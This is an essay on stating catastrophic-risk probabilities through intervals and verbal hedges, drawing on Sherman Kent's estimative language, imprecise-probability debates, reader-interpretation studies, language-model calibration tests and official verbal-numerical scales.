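# Probability intervals and verbal hedges in statements of catastrophic risk

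## What a statement of catastrophic risk says

People who assess catastrophic risks, such as a war, a reactor meltdown or an AI system that escapes control, have to tell others how likely the disaster is and how sure they are. Some give numbers, such as "0 to 5 per cent", others use words, such as "very low but not negligible", and many mix the two. None of these forms has one fixed meaning, so writers and readers can take the same statement to mean quite different things without noticing.

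In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted joint forecasts for the US intelligence services, issued one on the chance that the Soviet Union or its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. The office wrote that it could not determine what the Kremlin would do, but that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the text, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. Although they had all agreed to the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 at the low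 end to 80 to 20 at the high end.

Kent divided analysts into "poets" and "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" as a mild insult. The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general impression, and one of them accused Kent of trying to give language a bogus precision. The mathematicians, Kent among them, wanted each phrase to stand for a known range of odds. Kent conceded that the poets had a strong argument in that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. The Yugoslav case still seems to count against the poets, because 20 per cent and 80 per cent are opposite forecasts, so the board failed to convey even a general impression. This is one anecdote, and Kent was an interested party, but *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark published alongside Kent's essay,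 also found much disagreement over most phrases other than "probable" and its near equivalents.

### The parts of a risk statement

A complete risk statement has five parts: a harmful event, a time span, the conditions the assessor assumes, a probability, and the support for that probability. The Yugoslav estimate shows what happens when writers leave some of these parts vague.

The key sentence described the event as "an attack on Yugoslavia" without specifying who would attack or on what scale. Six weeks later, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) reported no major change in Soviet forces that bore on the likelihood of a Soviet attack, but said the satellite states had become better able to attack with little or no warning. The March wording covered both a Soviet attack and a satellite attack, which are different events and presumably had different odds.

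Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk as a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. They object to the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. On their approach, a claim about catastrophe has to include how much damage counts as a catastrophe.

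The same percentage can describe very different risks depending on the time span. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, describes risk in its simplest form as the probability of failure "in a given time frame". A steady risk of 5 per cent a year comes to about 40 per cent over ten years and more than 99 per cent over a century, while 5 per cent a century is about 0.05 per cent a year.

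Conditions matter just as much. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone but a great risk in a rowboat and a small one on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. One condition in the Yugoslav case was Western aid. The May review warned that the country would grow more vulnerable until arms arrived in quantity. The March sentence gave odds of a sort but included no assumption about aid.

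The probability may be a point estimate (a single number), a probability interval (a range with a lower and an upper end), or a verbal hedge (any wording that expresses uncertainty without a number). Some verbal hedges are probability words, such as "unlikely", "very low" and "almost certain", which place the event somewhere on the scale of likelihood. Others are possibility phrases, such as "possible", "cannot be ruled out" and "not negligible", which mean only that the event is not excluded.

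Kent wanted to keep "possible" for important matters on which nobody could estimate the odds, and to ban adjectives in front of it. He pointed out that in a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. "Serious possibility" broke his rule because "serious" hints at odds that "possibility" doesn't give. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on such wording, lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the phrases too indeterminate to be useful. That is fair if the reader wants odds, but an assessor who has none to offer can at least be honest about it by using Kent's "possible" without an adjective.

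The remaining part is the support, which assessors often compress into a confidence rating, a separate judgement (usually low, medium or high) of how good the evidence behind the estimate is. The March paper cited the extent of satellite military and propaganda preparations, but its key sentence contained no rating. In the May paper, recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the old conclusion, again without odds. That wording could mean either that an attack now seemed more likely or that the odds were the same but rested on better evidence.

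The likelihood of an event, the precision with which an assessor can estimate it, and the quality of the evidence are three different things. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses two coins to distinguish the first from the third. One coin is fair, and about half of a hundred tosses have come up heads. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has tossed it. A person might well give the same point estimate for both coins, a probability of one half for heads, even though the first estimate is based on the record of tosses and the second only on having no reason to favour either side.

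The width of an interval, the distance between its two ends, is an imperfect measure of the quality of the evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses report that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, their reports are more evidence than none, but the interval stays wide. Some physical processes have a frequency that never settles and wanders between fixed limits, so an honest assessor's interval stays wide however long anyone watches. An assessor can also name a narrow interval with no evidence at all.

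For small probabilities, the ratio of an interval's upper end to its lower end is a more informative measure of width than the difference between them. An interval from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent is about a tenth of a percentage point wide, but its upper end is a hundred times its lower end. An interval that starts at zero has no finite ratio. Width is also hard to interpret without knowing the coverage, which is how sure the assessor is that the interval contains the true or best-informed value. The same person with the same evidence will normally give a wider interval for 99 per cent coverage than for 50 per cent.

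### Five meanings of "0 to 5 per cent"

An interval such as "0 to 5 per cent", given without explanation, can mean at least five things, even though it looks more exact than a verbal hedge. A reader who assumes the wrong meaning will draw the wrong conclusions.

A probability interval may be a class on a verbal-numerical scale, an official list that assigns a range of probabilities to each probability word. Kent drew up an early one. He explained that if analysts were "almost certain" that Castro would not try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they still allowed a chance of "five percent or less" that he would, though Kent's own chart put "almost certainly not" at 7 per cent, give or take about 5. Other organisations divide the scale differently. In Teigen's comparison, the range from 0 to 5 per cent covers two classes on the European Food Safety Authority's scale and half of "very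 unlikely" on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's.

Whoever drew up the scale chose the ends of each class, so those ends do not show how much the assessor knows about the hazard. Someone who is sure that the chance is 4.9 per cent and someone who vaguely thinks it is around 1 per cent would choose the same class. The reader can infer only that the assessor's judgement falls somewhere within it.

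Kaplan and Garrick's work leads to a richer reading, in which an interval summarises a probability distribution over frequencies. They use "frequency" for how often something would happen in a long run of trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. To assess a project, they imagine undertaking it many times and counting the disasters. Nobody knows what the count would be, so the assessor spreads probability over the possible frequencies. Suppose an engineer gives 50 per cent weight to a disaster frequency of 0.1 per cent, 40 per cent weight to 1 per cent, and 10 per cent weight to 5 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of that distribution runs from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and a summary might well round it to "0 to 5".

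Here the reader does learn the coverage, and can infer that the engineer thinks a frequency above 5 per cent is unlikely. But the reader can't take the midpoint, 2.5 per cent, as the best estimate. This engineer is 90 per cent sure that the frequency is 1 per cent or less. The zero is also somewhat suspect. In a smooth distribution, 5 per cent of the probability should lie below the lower end of a middle-90 interval, and no frequency can be below zero. An exact zero therefore means that someone has rounded, that the interval is really a one-sided upper limit, or that the assessor thinks there is a real chance that the disaster is impossible.

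The same figures may be an expert spread, in which twenty people gave point estimates, with a lowest estimate of 0 and a highest of 5 per cent. Kent's board produced a spread of this kind, from 20 to 80 per cent, though each member may have been less unsure than that range suggests. An expert spread measures disagreement. It has no coverage, one eccentric can set either end, and asking more people can widen it but never narrow it. A reader can infer that someone estimated 0 and someone else 5 per cent, but concluding that the truth probably lies between them requires a separate argument.

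Averaging experts' probabilities can contradict a judgment they all share, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a calculation. Two experts agree that two events, say the failures of two safeguards, are independent. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both safeguards failing are therefore 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the averaged probability of each failure is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. Under the averaged probabilities, then, the failures are not independent, although both experts believe they are.

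Testing can also produce an interval from 0 to 5 per cent. Suppose a system completes 59 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. A statistician can then report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate lies between 0 and 5 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the method. Whatever the true rate, a tester who uses this method will set the upper limit too low at most one time in twenty. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this system's failure rate is below 5 per cent.

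Getting that probability requires a starting distribution, which Kaplan and Garrick show how to combine with the observed record using Bayes' theorem. The weight on each frequency is multiplied by the chance of the observed record at that frequency, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. After 59 clean trials, the engineer's weights of 50, 40 and 10 per cent become roughly 68, 32 and 1. Either way, the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. This is a severe limit for catastrophes, because testers can usually try out components or simulations but not the disaster itself.

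In the fifth meaning, the least familiar outside philosophy, "0 to 5 per cent" may describe a state of belief that consists of many probability values at once, none of them preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this state to a "credal committee", in which each member holds one precise opinion and the person believes whatever the committee agrees on. A reader may infer that the event is less likely than drawing one marked ball from ten, since every member thinks so. There is no answer to whether it is more or less likely than one in a hundred, because the members disagree. The range has no coverage probability, and its midpoint isn't worth reporting.

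Holding a set of probabilities is easy to confuse with being unsure of a single probability. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), which defends beliefs of the first kind, illustrates the difference with an AI example. One person believes that an AI catastrophe is 40 per cent likely, feels unsure of the figure, and reports 35 to 45 per cent. Another person's belief is itself the range 35 to 45 per cent. Only the second person holds a set of probabilities. That range is not a guess at the number this person would reach after more thought, because more thought might not narrow it.

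### Averaging a distribution, and refusing to

The engineer with three weighted frequencies can reduce them to one number. The project will go ahead once, and the disaster will either happen or not. Its probability is each frequency times its weight, added up:

(0.5 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 0.95 per cent.

More than half of that total comes from the worst case, which has only a tenth of the weight. Kaplan and Garrick use the same step to turn a probability curve over a coin's long-run frequency of heads into the probability of heads on the next toss.

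Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives two reasons why the sum has to come out this way, one of which is about betting. Suppose the engineer kept those weights but would buy a ticket for $3 that pays $100 if disaster strikes. Given those weights, the ticket is worth 95 cents. A counterparty could sell the engineer the ticket for $3, buy back the same payoff for 95 cents through bets tied to the separate frequencies, and keep $2.05 whatever happens.

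The other reason is about decisions. To compare two actions, one adds up the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability under each frequency and by the weight on that frequency. Regrouping the terms shows that the frequencies affect the total only through their weighted average. It makes sense to combine the frequencies and the weights because both end up as beliefs about the same event. Kyburg considers the objection that this mixes a physical frequency with a degree of belief, using the example of a bet on the tenth roll of a die of unknown loading. The tenth roll decides the bet, and the long-run frequency matters only as a guide to what to believe about that roll.

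For a single decision about a single event, the argument seems right, given the weights. Kaplan and Garrick warn, however, that analysts lose a great deal of information when they reduce risk curves to one figure. A colleague who is certain that the frequency is exactly 0.95 per cent would give the same figure as the engineer for one project. But if a hundred such projects went ahead, all with the same unknown frequency, the colleague would put the chance of at least one disaster at 61.5 per cent, and the engineer would put it at 40 per cent. After 59 trials without a disaster, the engineer's average would drop to about 0.42 per cent, and the colleague's would not change.

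Defenders of sets of probabilities mostly accept the arithmetic but deny that the evidence always supplies the weights. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that refusing to name a number can reflect a "clear and cool judgement" that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", rather than confusion (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

Giving every frequency equal weight is not neutral, because the result depends on the units used. Suppose we know only that a disaster has a yearly probability between 1 and 5 per cent. Giving equal weight to every probability in that range produces an average of 3 per cent. The same range can be expressed as an average waiting time of 20 to 100 years. Giving equal weight to every waiting time produces an average yearly probability of about 2 per cent, a third lower, from the same evidence.

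Defenders also appeal to how people choose. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For someone who simply goes by the odds, the first choice requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red, so no single probability for blue can justify both. A set of probabilities for blue running from 0 to 2/3 allows both choices. This evidence may be weak if people merely suspect that the game is rigged, which is how some economists explain the choices.

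*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010), the best-known attack on sets of probabilities, argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. In one version of the argument, someone is offered two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person whose probability for heads is the whole range from 0 to 1 has no firm reason to accept either bet alone, and so may turn down both and miss the sure $5. Critics answered that some decision rules for sets forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded this in an erratum. The argument therefore counts against particular rules for acting on a set of probabilities, but doesn't show that holding such a set is irrational.

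Carr (2019) raises a more awkward difficulty. If a single number is arbitrary, so are the two ends of a set, and it is hard to say why an end should be 5 per cent and not 4 or 6. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends are arbitrary but replies that a set is still less arbitrary than one exact figure. That seems true, but it is little help to a reader who has to act on the upper end.

The disagreement can affect whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose one costs $2 million and would remove all risk of a $100 million loss. For the engineer with an average of 0.95 per cent, the expected saving is $950,000, so the safeguard is not worth its price. For someone who holds the set from 0 to 5 per cent, the expected saving ranges from nothing to $5 million. Under the rule DiGiovanni favours, one option beats another only if it does better on every probability in the set. Neither buying nor declining does, so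 the choice has to rest on other grounds.

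## How people read words such as "unlikely" and "not negligible"

The word "unlikely" gives no figures, so readers supply their own, and these vary widely. People may also disagree about what "0 to 5 per cent" means, but they start from the same two figures.

### How far readers differ

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, interpreted such words. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports that used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writer meant. The researchers compared these estimates with the official scale for US intelligence reports, on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent.

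The study's main score was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, as a share of the whole span the two ranges cover. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 per cent, so a reader who takes it to mean 1 to 15 per cent shares 10 points out of a span of 19 and scores 53 per cent. Among people who saw only the words, the average overlap was 32 per cent. This figure overstates the misunderstanding, because the score also falls when a reader's range is merely narrower than the official one. An answer of 10 to 15 per cent lies entirely inside the official range but scores only 33 per cent. Readers' best estimates are probably a fairer test, and 59 per cent of those from the words-only group fell inside the official range. When the official range stood in brackets after the word, the average overlap rose to 66 per cent.

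Readers disagreed most about the low-probability words, which are the ones writers need for describing catastrophes. Their best estimates of the probability meant by "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice with unlikely events because they pay more attention to what happens than to what doesn't.

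"Possible" is vaguer still. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use and understand the word for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent. One person's range can be nearly as wide. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, cites physicians for whom "possible" covered a span of 63 percentage points.

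The members of Sherman Kent's board agreed on "serious possibility" without noticing that they disagreed about the odds, and this kind of oversight seems to be normal. According to Dhami and Mandel, how well people think they have communicated bears no relation to how well they have. That claim rests on an experiment about how people recognise each other's intentions in digital messages, so it supports the point about probability words only by analogy. Wintle and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave one group a link to the official scale and asked what the writer of each sentence meant, and 53 per cent of the group never opened the link. Some of them may just have been lazy, but anyone who expected "unlikely" to mean different things to different people had a good reason to open it.

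### Severity and base rates

Some of the variation comes from the event being described. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when describing the chance of various medical conditions. The conditions included warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and the doctor used the same words, such as "slight chance", for each (Patt and Schrag, 2003, *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*). People read the words as a higher chance when the condition seemed worse, and also when it seemed more common, a base-rate effect.

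Severity and base rate are hard to separate because mild ailments also tend to be common. Later experiments controlled for the base rate, including work by Harris and Corner (2011) on environmental risks. Ulmer and colleagues report that people still took the words to mean higher probabilities when the outcomes were worse. In one case, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent.

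A plausible explanation is that readers suspect the writer of softening bad news, so they adjust the probability upwards. Speakers do soften bad news. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which people had to tell a friend about a 50 per cent chance that the friend's shares would lose value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to say "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform were more likely to say "evenly probable". Readers will therefore overestimate the probability if they adjust for tact the writer didn't use, or underestimate it if they miss tact the writer did use. Dhami and Mandel also cite exchanges in which people thought severe events were less probable than mild ones, so writers can't be sure which way severity will shift a reader's estimate.

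The severity and rarity of a catastrophe should pull readers' interpretations of a probability word in opposite directions. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten and colleagues (1986) gave students matched forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was to begin with (its base rate). The students took neutral words such as "possible" to mean a much higher probability when the base rate was higher. A disaster that has never happened has no agreed base rate, so each reader has to use their own. Two people who disagree about the danger will probably both find that "possible" fits what they already thought.

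Context can also affect how people read numbers. In *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities*, people rated identical odds, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, as larger for hazards with catastrophic potential than for others. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, found that context also changes how certain a numerical forecast feels. Still, a reader to whom 1 in 1,000 feels large can check the figure and compare it with other risks while the page is at hand. Memory is less reliable. In an experiment that Patt and Schrag describe, people later recalled a higher numerical chance of catching malaria if the trip had been to Calcutta than if it had been to Honolulu.

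### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability but lead readers to think about different things. "A small chance of flooding" makes people think of how a flood could happen, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think of why it won't. Psychologists call this property directionality.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 301 UK residents each gave a numerical probability for one of four phrases. They also completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" by choosing either that the area was close to the river or that it was far from it. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount that fitted the phrase.

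| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The four averages are too close to count as different, but the reasons differ widely. A table that only translates words into numbers would not show that difference.

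Directionality also affects what people do, because the choice of phrase works as implicit advice for or against acting. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate an area when a landslide was called "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability" of occurring. Wintle and colleagues cite a medical example in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same number.

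The choice of phrase also affects how much agreement readers expect among scientists. Juanchich and colleagues showed 802 people a projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that warming would reach 3 °C, and asked how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average answer was 42 when the projection was described as "unlikely", 59 when it had "a small probability", and 62 when it had "a 10–33% probability". The wording made no difference to how worried people were, but in another experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The effect on attention looks solid and the effect on worry is less certain, but nearly all of these results come from UK residents reading about the climate.

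Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases like "a small probability" for unlikely but serious outcomes. Dhami and Mandel object that such phrases make people more cautious and so produce more false alarms. Whether that caution is a bias depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed disaster, and it would be better for readers to weigh those harms knowingly than to be swayed by the wording. Numbers aren't neutral either, since 79 per cent of the people who read "10–33%" thought of the warming happening rather than not happening.

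The last column of the table shows a different problem, the extremity effect, in which people tend to apply "unlikely" to outcomes at the very end of a range or beyond it. Juanchich and colleagues repeated the task with 481 people and a simpler graph, which showed how many climate models supported each amount of sea-level rise. Of those asked to name an "unlikely" rise, 60 per cent chose an amount that no model had produced, compared with 11 per cent for "a small possibility". People who passed every comprehension question chose extreme amounts just as often, so misreading the graph was not the cause. Yet when the researchers asked people to translate "unlikely" into a number, the average answer was 24 per cent.

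Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) tested whether giving a number removes this effect. According to Dhami and Mandel, the effect shrinks when the number stands alone, but adding a number to the word doesn't remove it, and "unlikely (20% likelihood)" produces more of it than "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Readers of a statement such as "a severe accident is unlikely" may therefore picture an accident far worse than any the assessor considered and then dismiss it, misjudging both the event and its probability.

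### What possibility phrases leave open

The possibility phrases "cannot be ruled out" and "not negligible" pose a logical problem as well as a psychological one, because neither sets an upper limit on the probability. Ulmer and colleagues describe a school of linguistics that treats an uncertainty phrase as true whenever the probability of the event exceeds some threshold. The threshold for "cannot be ruled out" is zero, so the phrase is true of a chance of one in a billion and also of a chance of 99 per cent. The threshold for "not negligible" is somewhat above zero, at the level below which people could reasonably ignore the risk.

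The level at which a risk becomes negligible depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs $2 million and removes all risk of a $100 million loss. If the buyer goes by expected loss, a risk below 2 per cent is negligible, because the safeguard would then cost more than it saves. If the possible loss is $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent. Two careful writers could therefore both use "not negligible" correctly but have in mind thresholds that differ by a factor of 100. A reader can tell which threshold the writer means only if the writer explains what would make the risk negligible.

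In practice, readers infer an upper limit on the probability even from a word like "possible". The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers are as informative as the occasion requires. On that assumption, a writer who calls a disaster "possible" presumably thinks it less than likely. This inference works well enough in ordinary conversation, but it is unreliable when the writer has no idea of the odds, wants to soften bad news, or prefers to commit to as little as possible. All three are common in writing about catastrophe.

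People seem to read "possible" in two different ways. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) draws on an older synthesis of 20 studies in which the answers for "possible" formed two groups, one near zero and one near 50 per cent, so the overall average of about 37 per cent describes neither group. People who answer near zero may understand only that the event is not ruled out, while those who answer near 50 per cent may take the word to mean that things could go either way.

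No outcome can prove a phrase such as "cannot be ruled out" wrong. If the disaster happens, the writer gave a warning, and if it doesn't, the writer only called it possible. Using the phrase many times therefore builds up no record that others can check, whereas they can check repeated estimates of 5 per cent because about one in twenty of those events should occur.

"Very low but not negligible", the sort of wording that some AI developers use, is better than either half alone because it gives a rough interval, with "very low" as the ceiling and "not negligible" as the floor. But the halves may draw readers' attention to opposite possibilities. In the flood experiment, "the likelihood is low" mostly led people to think of reasons why the event would not happen, whereas "not negligible" means that the risk can't be dismissed and presumably reminds readers that the event could happen. Readers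 can therefore find either reassurance or a warning in the phrase, depending on which they want.

### Writers want words and readers want numbers

Erev and Cohen (1990) found that people tend to prefer words when they describe uncertainty to others, and numbers when others describe it to them. The same person can hold both preferences, a mismatch that researchers now call the preference paradox.

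The mismatch between senders' preference for words and receivers' preference for numbers narrows as the stakes rise. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which physicians' preference for words was weaker when describing a drug's severe side effects than when describing its mild ones. They conclude that both senders and receivers want numbers when the stakes are high. That seems too optimistic about senders, since the same review lists intelligence analysts and forecasters of extreme weather among the people who prefer words.

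Reputation may partly explain why writers prefer words to numbers. In experiments that Dhami and Mandel review, forecasters who called an event with a 20 per cent chance "unlikely" lost more credibility when it happened than forecasters who said "20%". When it didn't happen, those who used a negative phrase looked better than those who gave a low number. An event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times in five, so "unlikely" usually helps a forecaster's reputation. For a disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year, a writer could benefit for decades. Even writers acting in good faith therefore have a reason, unrelated to informing readers, to prefer words.

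Stating a probability in words rather than numbers can change important decisions. In *Uncertainty and decision making*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues gave scientists and non-scientists a forecast of a volcanic eruption and asked whether they would evacuate a hypothetical town. Fewer participants chose to evacuate when the forecast used words than when it used equivalent numbers, and participants found the words more ambiguous. The gap was wider among the scientists, perhaps because they are more used to numbers and regard them as more certain.

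How much this proves depends on what "equivalent" means. If readers take a phrase to mean a lower chance than the number in the other version of the forecast, they are responding sensibly to a different message. *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) had already found that scientists and non-scientists translate probability phrases into different numbers. For an official issuing the warning, though, the cause hardly matters, because fewer people leave the town either way. The volcano study also found that many participants misunderstood how the probability related to the time span, even when it was given as a number, and more of them evacuated under the *less* likely of two scenarios.

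### Testing the case for words

Defenders of words have three main arguments: that words are easy to use, that they don't feign precision, and that they carry advice.

Probability words are easy to write, and people learn them before numbers and find them more natural, but this advantage mostly disappears when readers have to use the information. Dhami and Mandel report that people average and multiply probabilities less accurately when these are given as words. People also treat agreement between verbal forecasts as extra evidence. After two forecasts of "likely", they may conclude that an event is "very likely", whereas most people given two forecasts of 60 per cent stay at about 60 per cent. Two experts who each call a catastrophe "unlikely" could therefore leave the public thinking it very unlikely, even if both relied on the same data.

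The evidence suggests that words don't help people who are bad with numbers, although many writers believe they do. People with better numeracy interpret words more consistently too, and in Wintle and colleagues' experiment they came closer to the official ranges. Words are also too coarse for small probabilities. No pair of ordinary words will reliably distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. The average person has no more than about ten probability words, and readers tend to interpret the low ones as higher than intended. Wintle and colleagues found that people read even "almost no chance" as higher than its range on the official scale.

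The argument that numbers imply false precision is stronger. An assessor with no record of past cases and no good model may feel that "3 per cent" would be a pretence. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts at first resisted numbers because they feared percentages would look like scientific measurements. The analysts got used to numbers over an eight-year trial, and the unit's head reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements being made. Readers also seem to handle numbers better than the analysts feared. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which precise probabilities made national security officials keener to gather more information, and didn't make them overconfident or more willing to take risks.

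Writers can also give a number without claiming too much. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people understand round numbers as approximate, so "about 50 per cent" implies less precision than "52 per cent". Writers can also give a range, which Dhami and Mandel accept may be the best option for very complex problems, although readers have difficulties with ranges too. A more serious problem with the argument is that a vague word doesn't tell readers how unsure the writer is, because a writer can use "unlikely" on the basis of a thousand trials or a hunch.

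Probability words also carry advice, which can be useful in an emergency. Someone in the path of a landslide may need to be told to leave more than they need an estimate. But readers can't easily separate the advice from the estimate when both are presented as a statement of fact. Dhami and Mandel cite IPCC authors who admitted choosing probability terms partly to meet policymakers' demand for information they could act on. The right advice also depends on the reader, since a hospital and a holidaymaker facing the same 5 per cent chance of a flood should probably respond differently. Giving a number followed by an explicit recommendation can achieve everything the hidden advice does, while letting each reader accept the estimate and reject the recommendation.

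Dhami and Mandel think words are fine for everyday purposes, and that seems right, since people don't need a percentage to discuss whether a friend will be late. The case for words is weakest when readers who don't know the writer have to assess a rare, severe event from a written report.

### How language models read and write these words

Language models now help write and summarise many such reports, so their use of probability words matters too. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, ten times per model, and compared the results with the synthesis of human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave numbers close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. Most models also gave higher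 numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable". The human figures are decades old, so people's usage may have changed since.

The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5 came within 4.5 points of the original number on average. The small model Mistral-7B missed by 27 points, a larger error than it would have made by answering 50 every time.

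Petridis and colleagues conclude that people will tend to underestimate the probabilities that models express in words. For example, a person might read "unlikely" as 18 per cent when the model used it for 25. This conclusion assumes that models attach the same probabilities to words when writing as when reading. To test how models write, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts of floods, cancer and other events. Each forecast consisted of 100 probability estimates, and the models chose one of seven likelihood words to describe it. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger words for higher probabilities, while most of the smaller models did much worse.

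Judged against expert and IPCC ranges, all nine models tended to choose words that were too strong for the probability, which would lead readers to overestimate the risk. Petridis and colleagues predict the opposite. The two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models, so both results may be right. GPT-5.4 erred towards stronger words by only about one percentage point on average, and the direction of the error probably matters much less for the best models than for small ones.

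The models did worse when they had to describe how certain a forecast was. None scored above 0.40, and they used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the spread of the estimates. The test was a little unfair, because even the widest simulated forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and a sensible person might call them all fairly certain. A different way of scoring the spread raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57, which is still far below its score for likelihood. A reader who relies on such a model's summary may therefore get a good idea of how likely a disaster is but very little idea of how far to trust the estimate.

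## Official scales that assign number ranges to words

Sherman Kent wanted an official list that ties each probability word to a range of odds, and several large organisations now have one. The table compares four of these verbal-numerical scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses its scale in reports on climate science, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses its own in advice on food hazards. The other two belong to the US and UK intelligence agencies, whose analysts write forecasts for political leaders and officials.

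| IPCC | US intelligence (Directive 203) | UK intelligence (probability yardstick) | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% | Almost impossible, 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely, 0–5% (optional) | | | Extremely unlikely, 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 5–10% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–33% |
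| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–90% |
| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–95% |
| Extremely likely, 95–100% (optional) | | | Extremely likely, 95–99% |
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% | Almost certain, 99–100% |

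The scales often give different names to the same chance. An event with a 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC and EFSA scales. Someone who reads both climate and intelligence reports would have to remember which body wrote a sentence to know what range its wording refers to.

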